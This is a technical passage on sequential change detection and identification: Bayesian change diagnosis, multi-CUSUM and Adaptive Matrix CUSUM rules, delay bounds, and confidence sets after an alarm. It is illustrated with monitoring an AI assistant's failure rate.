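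Under $H_1$, this design takes slightly more than 37 observations on average, because Wald's test alone occasionally needs more than 37. Under $H_0$, it takes about 15, which is the 14.41 in the table plus the additional observations after a false alarm. The overall average is about 26, compared with 22.1 for the joint design and 36 for the fixed sample. The joint design therefore takes about a sixth fewer observations than this one. Nearly half of that saving arises under $H_0$, where Wald's approximate thresholds make the separate detector stricter than the 5% limits require. Adjusting the thresholds to hit those limits exactly would narrow the gap further.

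## Theorems for a change at an unknown time

The theorems for two fixed hypotheses do not cover a change at an unknown time in the record. *Bayesian Sequential Change Diagnosis* (Dayanik, Goulding and Poor, 2007) solves this problem exactly when the new distribution is one of a finite list of candidates. The solution also covers the size of a change, if the operator is willing to choose from a list of possible sizes.

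### A change to one of M distributions

The observations are independent, with baseline density $f_0$ before the change point $\nu$ and one of the candidate densities $f_1, \dots, f_M$ from then on. The operator knows all $M+1$ densities but not the change point or which candidate replaces the baseline. The probability that the change has already happened when monitoring begins is $p_0$. Otherwise, it happens at each observation with probability $\rho$ if it has not happened earlier, as in Shiryaev's formulation. Candidate $i$ has prior probability $w_i$, whatever the time of the change.

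At time $T$ the operator stops and reports one candidate, $j$. Each observation of delay costs $c$. A report before the change costs $a_{0j}$, a report of $j$ when the true candidate is $i$ costs $a_{ij}$, and a correct report costs nothing. Calling the baseline state 0, the operator minimises

$$c\,E[(T-\nu)^+] + \sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{i=0}^{M} a_{ij}\,P(\text{state } i \text{ at time } T,\ \text{report } j).$$

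An early alarm keeps the first term small but leaves few observations for telling the candidates apart. *Joint Detection and Identification of an Unobservable Change in the Distribution* (2007), a shorter conference version by the same three authors, points out that an operator who applies a detection method and an identification method separately does not account for this trade-off.

After any number of observations, everything relevant in the record fits into $M+1$ probabilities. Let $\pi_0$ be the posterior probability that the change has not happened yet, and $\pi_i$ the probability that it has happened and led to candidate $i$. When the next observation $x$ arrives, the new probabilities are

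$$\pi_0' = \frac{(1-\rho)\,\pi_0 f_0(x)}{D}, \qquad \pi_i' = \frac{(\pi_i + \rho\, w_i\, \pi_0)\, f_i(x)}{D},$$

where $D$ is the sum of all the numerators. The operator first moves a share $\rho$ of the "no change" probability to the candidates, then multiplies each probability by the density of the observation, and finally rescales.

In the numerical examples of Dayanik and colleagues, each observation takes one of four values. There are two equally likely candidates, $\rho$ is 1/20, and $p_0$ is 1/50. Suppose the first observed value has probability 0.25 under the baseline, 0.40 under candidate 1 and 0.10 under candidate 2.

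| Step | No change yet | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probabilities | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| After allowing for a change | 0.931 | 0.0345 | 0.0345 |
| Probability of the observed value | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Product | 0.2328 | 0.0138 | 0.0035 |
| New probabilities | 0.931 | 0.055 | 0.014 |

The probability of no change stays at 0.931 after the operator sees the value, because the value has probability 0.25 both under no change and under an even mixture of the two candidates. But if there has been a change, candidate 1 is now four times as likely as candidate 2. An observation can therefore be evidence about what the behaviour has changed to without being evidence about whether it has changed.

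### When to stop

If the operator stops now and reports $j$, the expected loss is $h_j(\pi) = \sum_i a_{ij}\pi_i$. The best report is the candidate with the smallest $h_j$, and $h(\pi)$ denotes that smallest value. Let $V(\pi)$ be the lowest expected cost from here on. Dayanik and colleagues prove that it satisfies

$$V(\pi) = \min\{\,h(\pi),\; c(1-\pi_0) + (\mathbb{T}V)(\pi)\,\},$$

where $(\mathbb{T}V)(\pi)$ is the average of $V$ over the possible posteriors after the next observation. The term $c(1-\pi_0)$ is the expected cost of waiting for that observation, since waiting adds to the delay only if the change has already happened. The operator stops as soon as $V(\pi) = h(\pi)$.

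Suppose the operator is certain a change has happened but considers both candidates equally likely, so $\pi = (0, 0.5, 0.5)$. Each observation of delay adds a loss of 1. If a wrong identification adds a loss of 3, stopping now has an expected loss of 1.5. One more observation would reduce that to 0.9 on average, but the reduction of 0.6 is less than the loss from the delay, so the operator stops and picks either candidate. If a wrong identification adds a loss of 10, the next observation reduces the expected loss from 5 to 3, so the operator waits. A detector designed without regard to identification would stop in both cases.

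The operator stops when the posterior lies in one of $M$ regions, one for each candidate. Each region is convex and contains the point where its candidate is certain. The regions are convex because $V$ is concave and each $h_j$ is linear. If $V$ equals $h_j$ at two points, then by concavity $V$ is at least $h_j$ on the segment between them. $V$ also never exceeds $h_j$, because the operator can always stop and report $j$, so the two are equal on the whole segment.

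In the paper's plots for two candidates, the regions touch when the penalty for a wrong identification is 3 and are separate when it is 10, with a false-alarm penalty of 10 in both. In the second plot, the gap between the regions contains posteriors like $(0, 0.5, 0.5)$, where the operator knows that something has changed and keeps observing to find out what. The waiting region can also split into two disconnected parts.

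Two older problems are special cases. With a false alarm cost of 1 and no cost for wrong identification, the total is Shiryaev's criterion. With $p_0 = 1$, the change has happened before the first observation, and the operator only has to choose among $M$ fixed hypotheses at a cost of $c$ per observation. When $M = 2$, this is the Bayesian problem behind Wald's test.

### Sizes on a grid

Dayanik and colleagues think of the candidates as different kinds of fault, such as the failure of one component or another in a factory. But the costs $a_{ij}$ can be any nonnegative numbers, so the same theorem covers estimation on a grid. Let the candidates be $M$ possible sizes of the change, $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_M$, and set

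$$a_{ij} = k\,(\delta_i - \delta_j)^2,$$

where $k$ is the loss per unit of squared error. If every false alarm costs the same amount $a_0$, the expected loss of stopping and reporting $\delta_j$ is

$$h_j(\pi) = a_0\pi_0 + k\,(1-\pi_0)\,[\,v + (m-\delta_j)^2\,],$$

where $m$ and $v$ are the posterior mean and variance of the size, given that a change has happened. The operator therefore reports the grid value closest to the posterior mean, and the remaining loss combines the risk of a false alarm with the posterior variance. These are the same ingredients as in the joint rule for two fixed hypotheses.

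For the assistant with a baseline failure rate of 5%, suppose the candidate rises are 1, 3 and 5 percentage points, with posterior probabilities of 0.18, 0.60 and 0.20, and the posterior probability of no change is 0.02. With $k = 1$, reporting 3 points gives an expected squared error of 1.52, of which 0.72 comes from the 1-point rise and 0.80 from the 5-point rise. Reporting 1 point gives 5.6, and reporting 5 points gives about 5.3. Whether the operator stops with an error of 1.52 or waits for a smaller one depends on $c$.

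In the theory for two fixed hypotheses, the failure rate is constant, so two counts summarise the whole record. When the change point is unknown and the size of the change can take any value, the operator would need the number of failures since every possible change point, and this list grows with each conversation. The grid avoids this growth because $M+1$ probabilities are always enough.

The posterior probabilities take little computation to update, but planning with them takes a lot. The operator has to compute $V$ at every possible posterior, because its value at each one depends on its values at those the next observation might lead to. If the operator rounds each probability to a multiple of 0.01, there are 5,151 possible posteriors for two candidates and 176,851 for three. Five candidates, enough to cover rises of 1 to 5 points in one-point steps, give 97 million. Half-point steps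 over the same range require nine candidates and give more than 4 trillion. The paper's examples go no higher than $M = 3$.

The standard method for computing $V$ starts from $h$ and applies the right-hand side of the equation again and again. After $N$ rounds it gives the lowest cost for an operator who may take at most $N$ further observations. The excess over the true minimum is at most

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{\bar h^2}{c} + \frac{\bar h}{\rho}\right),$$

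where $\bar h$ is the largest value of $h$. In the example with false alarms at 10 and wrong identifications at 3, this is $300/N$, so guaranteeing an excess below 0.1 would take 3,000 rounds.

Dayanik and colleagues suggest doing these calculations before monitoring starts and storing the boundary of each stopping region as a smooth curve, so that the operator can quickly check whether the posterior has crossed it. This does not reduce the number of posteriors in the advance calculation. For that problem, they point to simulation methods that fit a regression to the value function. Reinhard and Zoubir propose reinforcement learning and neural networks for the same problem in the theory of fixed hypotheses.

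### What the grid leaves unsolved

In August 2026, Reinhard and Zoubir described controlling both false alarms and the precision of the estimate as still an open problem when the size of the change can take a continuous range of values. They would accept a rule that is only asymptotically optimal, and they regard the results for fixed hypotheses as a good starting point.

The grid solution minimises a weighted sum of losses, whereas Reinhard and Zoubir want limits on the individual errors. An operator who requires a typical error of at most half a point would have to try different values of $k$, $c$ and $a_0$, solve the whole problem for each, and check the resulting precision. For fixed hypotheses, the weights are Lagrange multipliers and a search can find them systematically. A similar argument seems likely to work here, but Dayanik and colleagues do not give one.

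The grid also replaces the true size of the change with the nearest candidate. If the real rise is 2.4 points and the grid contains only 2 and 3, the model is slightly wrong and the optimality theorem no longer applies exactly. A finer grid should make the discrepancy small, but the theorem doesn't establish how quickly the loss approaches that of the continuous problem, and the calculation becomes infeasible long before the grid is fine.

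The cost includes the probability of a false alarm under the geometric prior, which depends on $\rho$, rather than the average run length. The precision is also averaged over the prior for the sizes, so a rule can meet a precision target on average and still estimate rare, large changes badly.

Finally, the model requires the operator to raise the alarm and report the size of the change at the same time, so the operator can't raise the alarm early and keep counting.

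### Several CUSUMs side by side

A much simpler rule is to run one CUSUM for each candidate against the baseline, stop when the first one reaches a common threshold $b$, and report its candidate. This takes only $M$ updates per observation and no planning. The average run length is at least $e^b/M$, so with three candidates a threshold of $\log 30{,}000$, about 10.3, guarantees an average of at least 10,000 observations between false alarms.

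Warner and Fellouris (2023), in *Worst-Case Misidentification Control in Sequential Change Diagnosis using the min-CuSum*, analysed this rule for several independent streams of data, exactly one of which changes. A company might monitor failures separately for several languages, for example, and want to know which language an update has damaged. They consider the probability of naming the wrong stream, given that no false alarm came before the change, and take the worst case over change points. It is at most

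$$C\,b\,e^{-b}, \qquad C = (M-1)\left(1 + \max_i \frac{1}{I_i}\right),$$

apart from a correction factor that tends to 1 as $b$ grows. Here $I_i$ is the average amount by which the right CUSUM rises per observation after the change, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the baseline. For three streams of normal data whose mean moves from 0 to 1 in units of the standard deviation, $I_i$ is 1/2 and $C$ is 6. At the threshold of 10.3, the bound without its correction factor is about 0.2%.

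So a threshold high enough to make false alarms rare also makes misidentification rare in this setting. Warner and Fellouris conclude that, among all rules that meet the limits on both errors, this rule asymptotically has the smallest possible delay by Lorden's criterion, whichever stream changes. The result requires the limit on false alarms to tighten sufficiently faster than the limit on misidentification. Under that condition, the requirement to identify the stream adds no delay to first order, so a rule designed only for detection is good enough.

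In their simulations with three streams and 10,000 runs per setting, misidentification fell roughly exponentially as the threshold rose. It was more common when the change came after 20 observations than when it was present from the start, but delaying the change to observation 100 made almost no further difference. They also simulated a change in two streams at once, with every combination of streams as a candidate. Of the three mistakes they plotted, reporting only one of the two affected streams was the most frequent.

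Candidate sizes resemble this last case more than the case of a single changed stream. The general theorem behind the result requires the true distribution to be at least as close to the baseline as to the rival candidate in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose the assistant's failure rate rises from 5% to 8% and the list also includes 10%. The divergence of 8% from the baseline is 0.0081 per conversation, but from 10% it is only 0.0024, so the condition fails. The CUSUM designed for 10% therefore rises too, by 0.0057 per conversation on average.

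If both CUSUMs start from zero at the change, the correct one, for 8%, leads by about 1.0 on average after 410 conversations, the typical delay calculated earlier for a well-tuned CUSUM. The standard deviation of that lead is about 1.3, so the 10% CUSUM is wrongly ahead roughly one time in four. This error is more likely when a run of failures triggers an early alarm, because each failure adds 0.69 to the 10% CUSUM and only 0.47 to the 8% CUSUM.

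Confusion between neighbouring sizes does no harm if the operator only wants the alarm. Geng, Bayraktar and Lai (2017), in *Multi-Chart Detection Procedure for Bayesian Quickest Change-Point Detection*, run a separate statistic for each value on a grid and stop when any of them crosses its threshold. Each statistic follows the recursion

$$R_n = (1 + R_{n-1})\,\frac{L_n}{1-\rho},$$

where $L_n$ is the likelihood ratio of the latest observation. Multiplied by $\rho$, it equals the posterior odds of a change to that value. If the statistic for 8% stands at 10 and $\rho$ is one in a thousand, a failure raises it to 17.6.

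Geng and colleagues show that the procedure is asymptotically optimal when the true value is on the grid. When it lies between grid points, a suitable grid keeps the loss below any chosen small constant as false alarms become rare. The computation per observation grows linearly with the number of grid points, so a fine grid is practical for detection. However, the procedure does not control how accurately the operator estimates the size of the change.

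The first CUSUM to cross is much more reliable for the coarser question of whether the failure rate has risen or fallen. A rise moves the distribution away from every candidate below the baseline, so the CUSUM for a fall tends to stay near zero. Warner and Fellouris obtain an exponential bound on misidentification here too, but it requires a condition on how the CUSUMs behave before the change when no alarm has sounded. The condition holds if the change is present from the start, but whether it holds for later changes is an open question.

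### How normal data can mislead the identification

Methods built for identification compare the candidates with each other as well as with the baseline. In 1995, Nikiforov published the earliest of these methods that does not use a prior. For each candidate, his procedure searches for a time from which the data favour that candidate over the baseline and every other candidate. *An Asymptotic Theory of Joint Sequential Changepoint Detection and Identification* (Tartakovsky, 2021) summarises the result that, for i.i.d. data and fully known candidates, the procedure is asymptotically optimal when both the average run length and the mean time to a false identification become large.

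*Sequential Change Diagnosis Revisited and the Adaptive Matrix CuSum* (Warner and Fellouris, 2022) describes two drawbacks. The search takes longer with every new observation, and the guarantee on identification covers only changes that are present when monitoring begins. If a change happens later, the probability of misidentification can be high, because data from before the change enter the comparison between candidates.

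The effect is easiest to see in the Matrix CUSUM, which Oskiper and Poor introduced in 2002. It runs a CUSUM for every pair of candidates and reports a candidate only if it beats the baseline and every other candidate. Suppose the candidate rates for the assistant are 6% and 10%. While the rate is still 5%, the data fit 6% better than 10%, so the CUSUM that favours 6% over 10% rises by about 0.016 per conversation on average. After 10,000 normal conversations, it is about 158.

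If the rate then jumps to 10%, this sum falls by only 0.012 per conversation and takes about 13,000 conversations to return to zero. Long before that, the CUSUM for 6% against the baseline has also reached its threshold, so the operator reports a rise of 1 point when the true rise is 5. The longer the assistant has worked normally, the longer this error persists.

Lai's remedy, in 2000, was to restrict Nikiforov's search to a window of recent observations. The window must be long enough to detect the change and short enough to exclude most of the normal data. Lai derived an asymptotic lower bound on its length, but Warner and Fellouris find it unclear how to choose the window in general so that identification meets a given limit. According to Tartakovsky, Lai also extended the theory to dependent data and unknown parameters, for one specific loss function.

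In 2000, Nikiforov proposed another method, which needs no window. It compares the CUSUMs, each computed against the baseline, and stops when one exceeds all the others by a set margin. His guarantee on the delay uses Pollak's criterion, which is weaker than Lorden's. He also argued that the method limits misidentification for every possible change point. Warner and Fellouris dispute this because the proof omits the condition that no false alarm has occurred before the change. In their view, the proof establishes the limit for some change points but not necessarily all.

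Their own method, the Adaptive Matrix CUSUM, adds a reset to the Matrix CUSUM. Whenever the CUSUM for candidate $i$ against the baseline returns to zero, the operator also sets all the comparisons in favour of $i$ to zero. The last such reset estimates the change point, so the comparisons use mostly data from after the change. In the example above, the 158 points in favour of 6% would never accumulate.

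Warner and Fellouris prove that this method asymptotically has the smallest possible delay by Lorden's criterion under limits on both errors. The result requires $\log\gamma$ to grow faster than $\log(1/\beta)$ and $\beta\log\gamma$ to go to zero, where $\gamma$ is the required average run length and $\beta$ is the permitted probability of misidentification. They prove the guarantee for a certain set of change points and conjecture that it holds for all change points.

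They also compared the methods in simulations with two streams of normal data, where a change could affect either stream or both. They set the average run length at 100 observations and tried change points up to observation 50. The Matrix CUSUM's worst-case probability of misidentification was close to 1, even with a long permitted delay. The probability was not much above 0.2 for the Adaptive Matrix CUSUM and for the simpler method of choosing the first CUSUM to cross, even with short delays. The adaptive method did at least as well as the first-to-cross method at every delay they tried, and the two were nearly equal when only one stream could change and the permitted delay was long.

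### The time to detect and the time to identify

Tartakovsky's theorem shows most clearly when identification adds to the delay. It covers several independent streams, one of which changes, with a prior distribution for the change point. The observations within a stream may depend on each other, as long as the log likelihood ratio per observation settles down to a constant quickly enough. As the permitted probabilities of a false alarm, $\alpha$, and of misidentification, $\beta$, go to zero, the smallest possible mean delay for a change in stream $i$ approaches

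$$\max\left\{\frac{|\log\alpha|}{I_i + \mu},\; \max_{j\ne i}\frac{|\log\beta|}{I_{ij}}\right\},$$

where $I_{ij}$ is the average evidence per observation for stream $i$ over stream $j$. The constant $\mu$ is the rate at which the prior probability of a very late change falls off, and is close to $\rho$ for a geometric prior with a small $\rho$.

The delay is the longer of the time needed to detect the change and the time needed to identify the stream, because the same observations are used for both. If detection takes longer, identification adds no delay. Tartakovsky proposes a rule that achieves this delay to first order. It tracks the posterior odds of a change in each stream and compares every pair of streams. For example, a threshold of 99 on the odds for a stream keeps the probability of a false alarm naming that stream at or below 1%. If the size of the change is unknown, the rule averages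 over its possible values rather than estimating it.

For candidate sizes, Warner and Fellouris prove an upper bound of the same form on the worst-case delay of the Adaptive Matrix CUSUM. To first order, the delay is at most the larger of $b/I_i$ and $h/I_i^*$, where $b$ is the threshold against the baseline, $h$ is the threshold against rival candidates, and $I_i^*$ is the evidence per observation against the closest rival.

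Suppose the assistant's failure rate rises to 8% and the candidates are 6%, 8% and 10%. With $b = 10.3$, detection takes about 1,280 conversations by this formula. If $h = |\log 0.05| \approx 3.0$, identification takes about 1,260, so it adds no time beyond detection. With candidates one point apart, the closest alternative to 8% is 9%, and the evidence per conversation falls from 0.0024 to 0.0006. Identification then takes about 4,700 conversations, while detection takes only about 1,340. Halving the spacing between candidates roughly quadruples the time needed to tell them apart.

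These figures use only the leading terms, and a threshold of 3.0 does not guarantee at most 5% misidentification. Warner and Fellouris's bound multiplies $e^{-h}$ by the expected delay, so with a delay of 1,280 conversations $h$ would have to exceed 10. That more than triples the identification time, even for candidates two points apart. The correction becomes negligible in the limit their theorem describes, but for an assistant with a 5% limit on misidentification it is larger than the leading term. The bound may well be as conservative as the run-length guarantee for a single CUSUM. If so, a threshold chosen by simulation would be considerably lower.

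## Calculations of what separate monitoring loses

Without an exact theory for sizes that can take any value, the obvious practice is to run a CUSUM and estimate the rise afterwards. Simple arithmetic gives a fair estimate of the loss from separating these steps, which depends mainly on which data are available to the estimator and whether observation continues after the alarm.

### Lost information and lost optimality

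An estimator loses information when it sees less than the detector saw. Suppose the detector has all the marks, $X$, and passes on only a summary, $Y$, such as the bare fact of an alarm. Anything the operator can calculate from $Y$ the operator could also calculate from $X$, so the best estimate from $X$ is at least as accurate. The general form of this argument is the data processing inequality,

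$$I(\theta; Y) \le I(\theta; X),$$

where $I(\theta; X)$, the mutual information, is the average amount by which seeing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $\theta$. The two sides are equal if $Y$ keeps everything in $X$ that bears on $\theta$, as the counts of conversations and failures do for i.i.d. marks after a known change point.

A separate design can meet every requirement and still be worse than a joint one, because its stopping time doesn't depend on how precise the estimate is. This happened in Reinhard and Zoubir's 2026 simulation. They use radar beams to illustrate the conflict between detection and estimation. A strong but wide peak leaves no doubt that there is a target, but its position remains very uncertain. A narrow peak barely above the noise would give a precise position for a target that may not exist.

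An operator can prevent the loss of information cheaply by storing the marks. Making up for stopping too early requires more observations, which may be expensive or impossible to get.

### The precision available at an alarm

How precise is an estimate at the moment a good detector raises the alarm? Take normally distributed observations whose mean shifts by $\delta$ standard deviations. Xie and colleagues give the smallest possible delay, to first order, as $\ln\gamma$ divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the baseline, where $\gamma$ is the average run length. For this shift the divergence is $\delta^2/2$, so the number of observations between the change and the alarm is about

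$$n = \frac{2\ln\gamma}{\delta^2}.$$

The mean of $n$ observations has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations. Dividing by $\delta$ gives the relative standard error of the estimated shift:

$$\frac{1}{\delta\sqrt{n}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\ln\gamma}}.$$

The relative standard error does not depend on the size of the shift. A smaller shift needs a more precise estimate, but it also takes longer to detect, so more data are collected, and the two effects balance. At an average run length of 10,000, the relative standard error is 23%.

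Stricter control of false alarms hardly improves this figure. Raising the average run length to a million reduces the relative standard error only to 19%. A standard error of 10% takes $100/\delta^2$ observations, about 5.4 times as many as the detector needs to raise the alarm at $\gamma = 10{,}000$. Reaching 10% by raising the detector's threshold alone would require an average run length of $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$ observations. A precise estimate therefore needs extra observations even when false alarms are strictly controlled, whereas identifying the changed stream in Warner and Fellouris's setting did not.

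For the assistant, whose failure rate rises from 5% to 8%, the divergence is 0.0081 per conversation. The first-order delay is 9.21/0.0081, or about 1,140 conversations. The standard error is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.08 \times 0.92}{1{,}140}} \approx 0.8 \text{ percentage points},$$

which is 27% of the 3-point rise. It is slightly more than 23% because failures at a rate of 8% vary more than at 5%. A standard error of 0.3 points, a tenth of the rise, takes about 8,200 conversations, seven times as many as the alarm.

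These figures assume that the operator knows the exact baseline and when the change happened. Errors in the baseline add to the uncertainty. A wrong guess at the change point does too, because it mixes normal conversations into the estimate or leaves out some of the affected ones.

The first-order formula also overstates precision, because it overstates the delay. At the 410 conversations that a well-tuned CUSUM needs, the standard error is 1.3 points, or 45% of the rise. Tuning the detector for speed leaves less data at the alarm for estimating the size. The formula overstates the delay most for small shifts. At an average run length of 10,000, it gives a delay of 18 observations for a shift of one standard deviation, while the Brownian-motion approximation behind the figure of 410 gives about 15. For a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, the delays are about 1,840 and 600. With the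 shorter delays, the relative standard error at the alarm is 26% for the larger shift and 41% for the smaller one, so the cancellation is only approximate and the estimates are poorer for small changes.

### Four arrangements

The loss depends on how the operator connects the detector to the estimator. The table compares the main possibilities for the assistant, using the first-order delay and counting only marked conversations. In the last row, each monitor gets half of the marks.

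| Arrangement | Conversations from change to alarm | Standard error at the alarm | Conversations from change to a standard error of 0.3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared marks, observation continues | 1,140 | 0.8 points | 8,200 |
| Shared marks, observation ends at the alarm | 1,140 | 0.8 points | never |
| Estimator sees only the marks after the alarm | 1,140 | no estimate yet | 9,300 |
| Estimator sees only the alarm | 1,140 | no estimate | never |
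| Two monitors with half the marks each | 2,280 | 0.8 points | 16,400 |

Separate monitoring loses almost nothing if detection and estimation share the raw marks and observation continues after the alarm. The operator learns of the change as early as the best detector can signal it, and the estimate reaches the required precision as soon as there are enough data. The main waste comes from following up false alarms, each of which starts a count that could run for several thousand conversations, although the operator can abandon it once the new marks look normal.

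If the record ends at the alarm, no information is lost, because the estimator still has every mark. But no estimator can reduce the standard error below 0.8 points unless the alarm is delayed. A joint design has the most to offer in this arrangement because it can weigh that delay against the gain in precision.

An estimator that uses only conversations after the alarm loses the 1,140 that triggered it, which adds only 14% to the time needed to reach a standard error of 0.3 points. In return, if the alarm is genuine, every conversation the estimator uses comes from after the change, so the operator does not have to estimate the change point, and the detector has not selected these conversations for their failures.

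The alarm alone is far less useful. When the change point is unknown, an alarm at conversation 30,000 could follow a small rise at 28,000 or a large one at 29,700, so it adds little to what the operator already believed about likely sizes. The alarm time becomes informative if the operator knows that any change must have come with a particular release. Suppose the CUSUM for an 8% failure rate has a threshold of 9.21 and has not returned to zero since the release. An alarm after 1,140 conversations implies a failure rate of about 8%, and an alarm after 600 implies about 9.5%.

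Splitting the marks is the least efficient arrangement. A company might do it without much thought, for example by giving its safety team and its quality team separate samples from the same pool of human ratings. With half the marks, the detector needs twice as much rated traffic to detect the change. Pooling the teams' records at the alarm reduces the standard error from 0.8 to 0.57 points but does not undo the delay in detection. Separate samples have one statistical advantage. The estimator's marks do not affect when the alarm sounds, so a chance run of strong evidence in the detector's sample does not distort the estimate.

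### Early alarms overstate the change

That distortion can be large when the estimator uses the same marks as the detector. It is easiest to calculate for the generalised likelihood ratio detector, which fits the size of the shift to the data as it goes. Let the baseline mean be 0 and the standard deviation 1. If the last $n$ observations have mean $\bar{x}$, the log likelihood ratio for a shift of $\delta$ that began with them is $n(\bar{x}\delta - \delta^2/2)$. This is largest at $\delta = \bar{x}$, where it equals $n\bar{x}^2/2$. The detector takes the largest value over all possible starting points and raises the alarm when it reaches a threshold $h$. At that moment, apart from a small overshoot,

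$$\frac{n\bar{x}^2}{2} = h, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \bar{x} = \sqrt{\frac{2h}{n}}.$$

The estimated shift therefore depends almost entirely on $n$, the estimated time since the change. With $h = 9.21$ and a true shift of 0.5, a typical alarm comes after about 74 observations and gives the correct estimate. An alarm after 37 observations gives an estimate of 0.71, which is 41% too high, and one after 147 gives 0.35.

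These errors make the estimate too high on average. If alarms after 37 and 111 observations were equally likely, the mean time would still be 74, but the estimates would be 0.71 and 0.41, which average 0.56. When the operator knows the change point, the average overstatement is about $1/h$ of the true shift by a rough expansion, or 11% at this threshold.

False alarms are affected most. If 74 normal observations happen to average 0.5, the detector raises the alarm and reports the same shift as it would after a real change of that size, so the estimate at the alarm can't help the operator decide whether the alarm is genuine. Further observation can help, because after another 326 normal observations the average since the supposed change falls to about 0.09. If the shift of 0.5 is real and the alarm came early, after 37 observations with an estimate of 0.71, the excess of 0.21 in the estimate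 shrinks to about 0.02 by observation 400.

This problem also occurs in medical trials that stop early because a treatment seems to work. *Covariate Adjustment in Bayesian Adaptive Randomized Controlled Trials* (2022) cites a 2019 analysis by Walter and colleagues, who found that such trials tend to overestimate the treatment effect, and that the risk is greater when the stopping threshold is stricter. The second finding probably doesn't apply to a monitor. A trial has a planned end, so only unusually favourable data can cross a strict threshold before then. A monitor runs until it raises an alarm, so a higher threshold gives it more observations and a smaller average bias.

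An ordinary confidence interval around the estimate will not solve this problem. The usual interval assumes that, for a fixed number $n$ of normal observations with variance 1, the error of the sample mean multiplied by $\sqrt{n}$ has mean 0 and variance 1. *Bias correction and confidence intervals following sequential tests* notes that a stopping time based on the data changes both the mean and the variance. It reviews the statistician Michael Woodroofe's correction for normal data and extends it to other distributions. These corrections were developed for sequential tests, in which all the observations come from one distribution. After a change at an unknown time, the operator also has to allow for uncertainty about where the affected data begin.

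### Confidence sets after an alarm

The most general method for this comes from Saha and Ramdas (2025), *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization*. It works with any detector that the operator can rerun on simulated data, even if the detector's inner workings are unknown. It produces a set of plausible change points and uses that set to construct an interval for the new parameter.

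The guarantee covers only alarms that come after the change. If $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of plausible change points and $T$ the time of the alarm,

$$P(\nu \in \mathcal{C} \mid T \ge \nu) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

Saha and Ramdas prove that nothing stronger is possible for a detector with a finite average run length if the set can contain only times up to the alarm. If the change comes late enough, such a detector will raise a false alarm first, and the set cannot contain the true change point because it comes after the alarm.

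To construct the set, the operator tests every time $t$ up to the alarm as a possible change point. If the real change came later than $t$, some of the marks just after $t$ are normal, and they will favour the baseline over the new distribution. If the real change came earlier, the marks just before $t$ will favour the new distribution. The operator computes the likelihood ratio in favour of the baseline for every stretch that starts at $t$, and the likelihood ratio in favour of the new distribution for every stretch that ends just before $t$. Let $M_t$ be the largest of all these ratios. The time $t$ stays in the set if

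$$M_t < \frac{2}{\alpha\, r_t},$$

where $r_t$ is the probability that the detector would still be running at $t$ if nothing had changed. The operator estimates $r_t$ by running the detector on simulated baseline data.

The threshold follows from a general inequality. If $t$ is the true change point, each kind of likelihood ratio has probability at most $\alpha/2$ of ever reaching $2/\alpha$, so the probability that either kind does is at most $\alpha$. The factor $r_t$ accounts for the condition that no false alarm comes before the change. A test that wrongly rejects the true change point in at most a fraction $\alpha r_t$ of all runs does so in at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the runs that reach it without a false alarm. The same inequality holds for e-processes, which are nonnegative running measures of evidence whose expected value is at most one at any stopping time if the hypothesis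 under test is true. Saha and Ramdas use them in place of likelihood ratios, which lets them allow for a new distribution of unknown form.

For the assistant, suppose $\alpha$ is 10% and the detector had a 50% chance of running as long as it did without a false alarm. The threshold is then 40. On average, a normal conversation favours 5% over 8% by only 0.0070 on the log scale, so it takes about 530 normal conversations to rule out a candidate change point that is too early. The set of plausible change points will therefore extend several hundred conversations before the true one.

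To get an interval for the new failure rate, the operator computes a confidence sequence for each surviving $t$ from the marks between $t$ and the alarm. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each number of observations, that all contain the true value with a stated probability. It remains valid when the data determine the stopping time. The operator then reports every value that lies in at least one of these intervals. If each confidence sequence fails with probability at most $\eta r_t$, the final interval contains the new rate with probability at least $1 - \alpha - \eta$, again on condition that the alarm follows the change. Subtracting a known baseline gives an interval for the size of the change. Saha and Ramdas warn that using only the marks after the latest surviving change point is not valid, because the data then determine both ends of the sample.

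The basic version assumes independent observations and a known baseline. If the operator knows only a range for the baseline, that range must not overlap with the range for the new distribution, and it must contain one value at which false alarms come soonest. When the baseline failure rate is at most 5% and the detector is a CUSUM for a rise, that value is 5%. Saha and Ramdas also have a simulation-based version that allows observations to be dependent, but the operator must know the form of the dependence.

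In their simulations the intervals were reliable but very wide. They shifted the mean of normal data from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 1, and gave the procedure only a lower bound on the new mean, either 0.75 or 0.9. In 500 runs per setting, the intervals contained the true mean in 98% or 99% of the runs in which the alarm followed the change, above the theoretical minimum of 85%. Their average length was between 1.2 and 1.5, more than the shift itself. The average lower end was 0.75 or 0.76 with the bound of 0.75, and 0.90 with the bound of 0.9, so it came almost entirely from the assumed bound rather than the data.

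The intervals are this wide largely because the alarm came, on average, only 12 to 14 observations after the change. Even with a known change point and a fixed sample of 15 observations, an 85% interval would be about 0.75 long. When Saha and Ramdas gave the procedure only a range for the baseline as well, the detector became slower, and the intervals for the new mean became shorter despite the extra uncertainty. In the setting with a minimum of 0.75 and a change at observation 100, the delay rose from 14 to 23 observations and the average length fell from 1.37 to 1.19. They describe the conflict between quick alarms and precise estimates as a limitation of any inference after detection.

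The main alternative is an interval that Yanhong Wu proposed in 2006 for normally distributed data monitored with a CUSUM. It subtracts an approximate bias from the estimate and adjusts the standard error. Saha and Ramdas compared it with their own interval at a target coverage of 85%, again counting only alarms raised after the change.

| Change in mean | Time of change | Length, Saha and Ramdas | Length, Wu | Coverage, Saha and Ramdas | Coverage, Wu |
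|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 to 0.25 | 100 | 1.46 | 0.47 | 99% | 77% |
| −0.3 to 0.3 | 100 | 1.43 | 0.51 | 98% | 76% |
| −0.25 to 0.25 | 500 | 1.48 | 0.49 | 99% | 78% |
| −0.3 to 0.3 | 500 | 1.49 | 0.51 | 99% | 79% |

Wu's intervals are too short, and Saha and Ramdas's are longer than necessary. If the remaining errors are roughly normal, lengthening Wu's intervals by about a fifth would bring their coverage close to 85%. This suggests that a reasonable length is about 0.6 for a shift of 0.5 or 0.6. An operator who needs a guarantee has to accept an interval more than twice that long.

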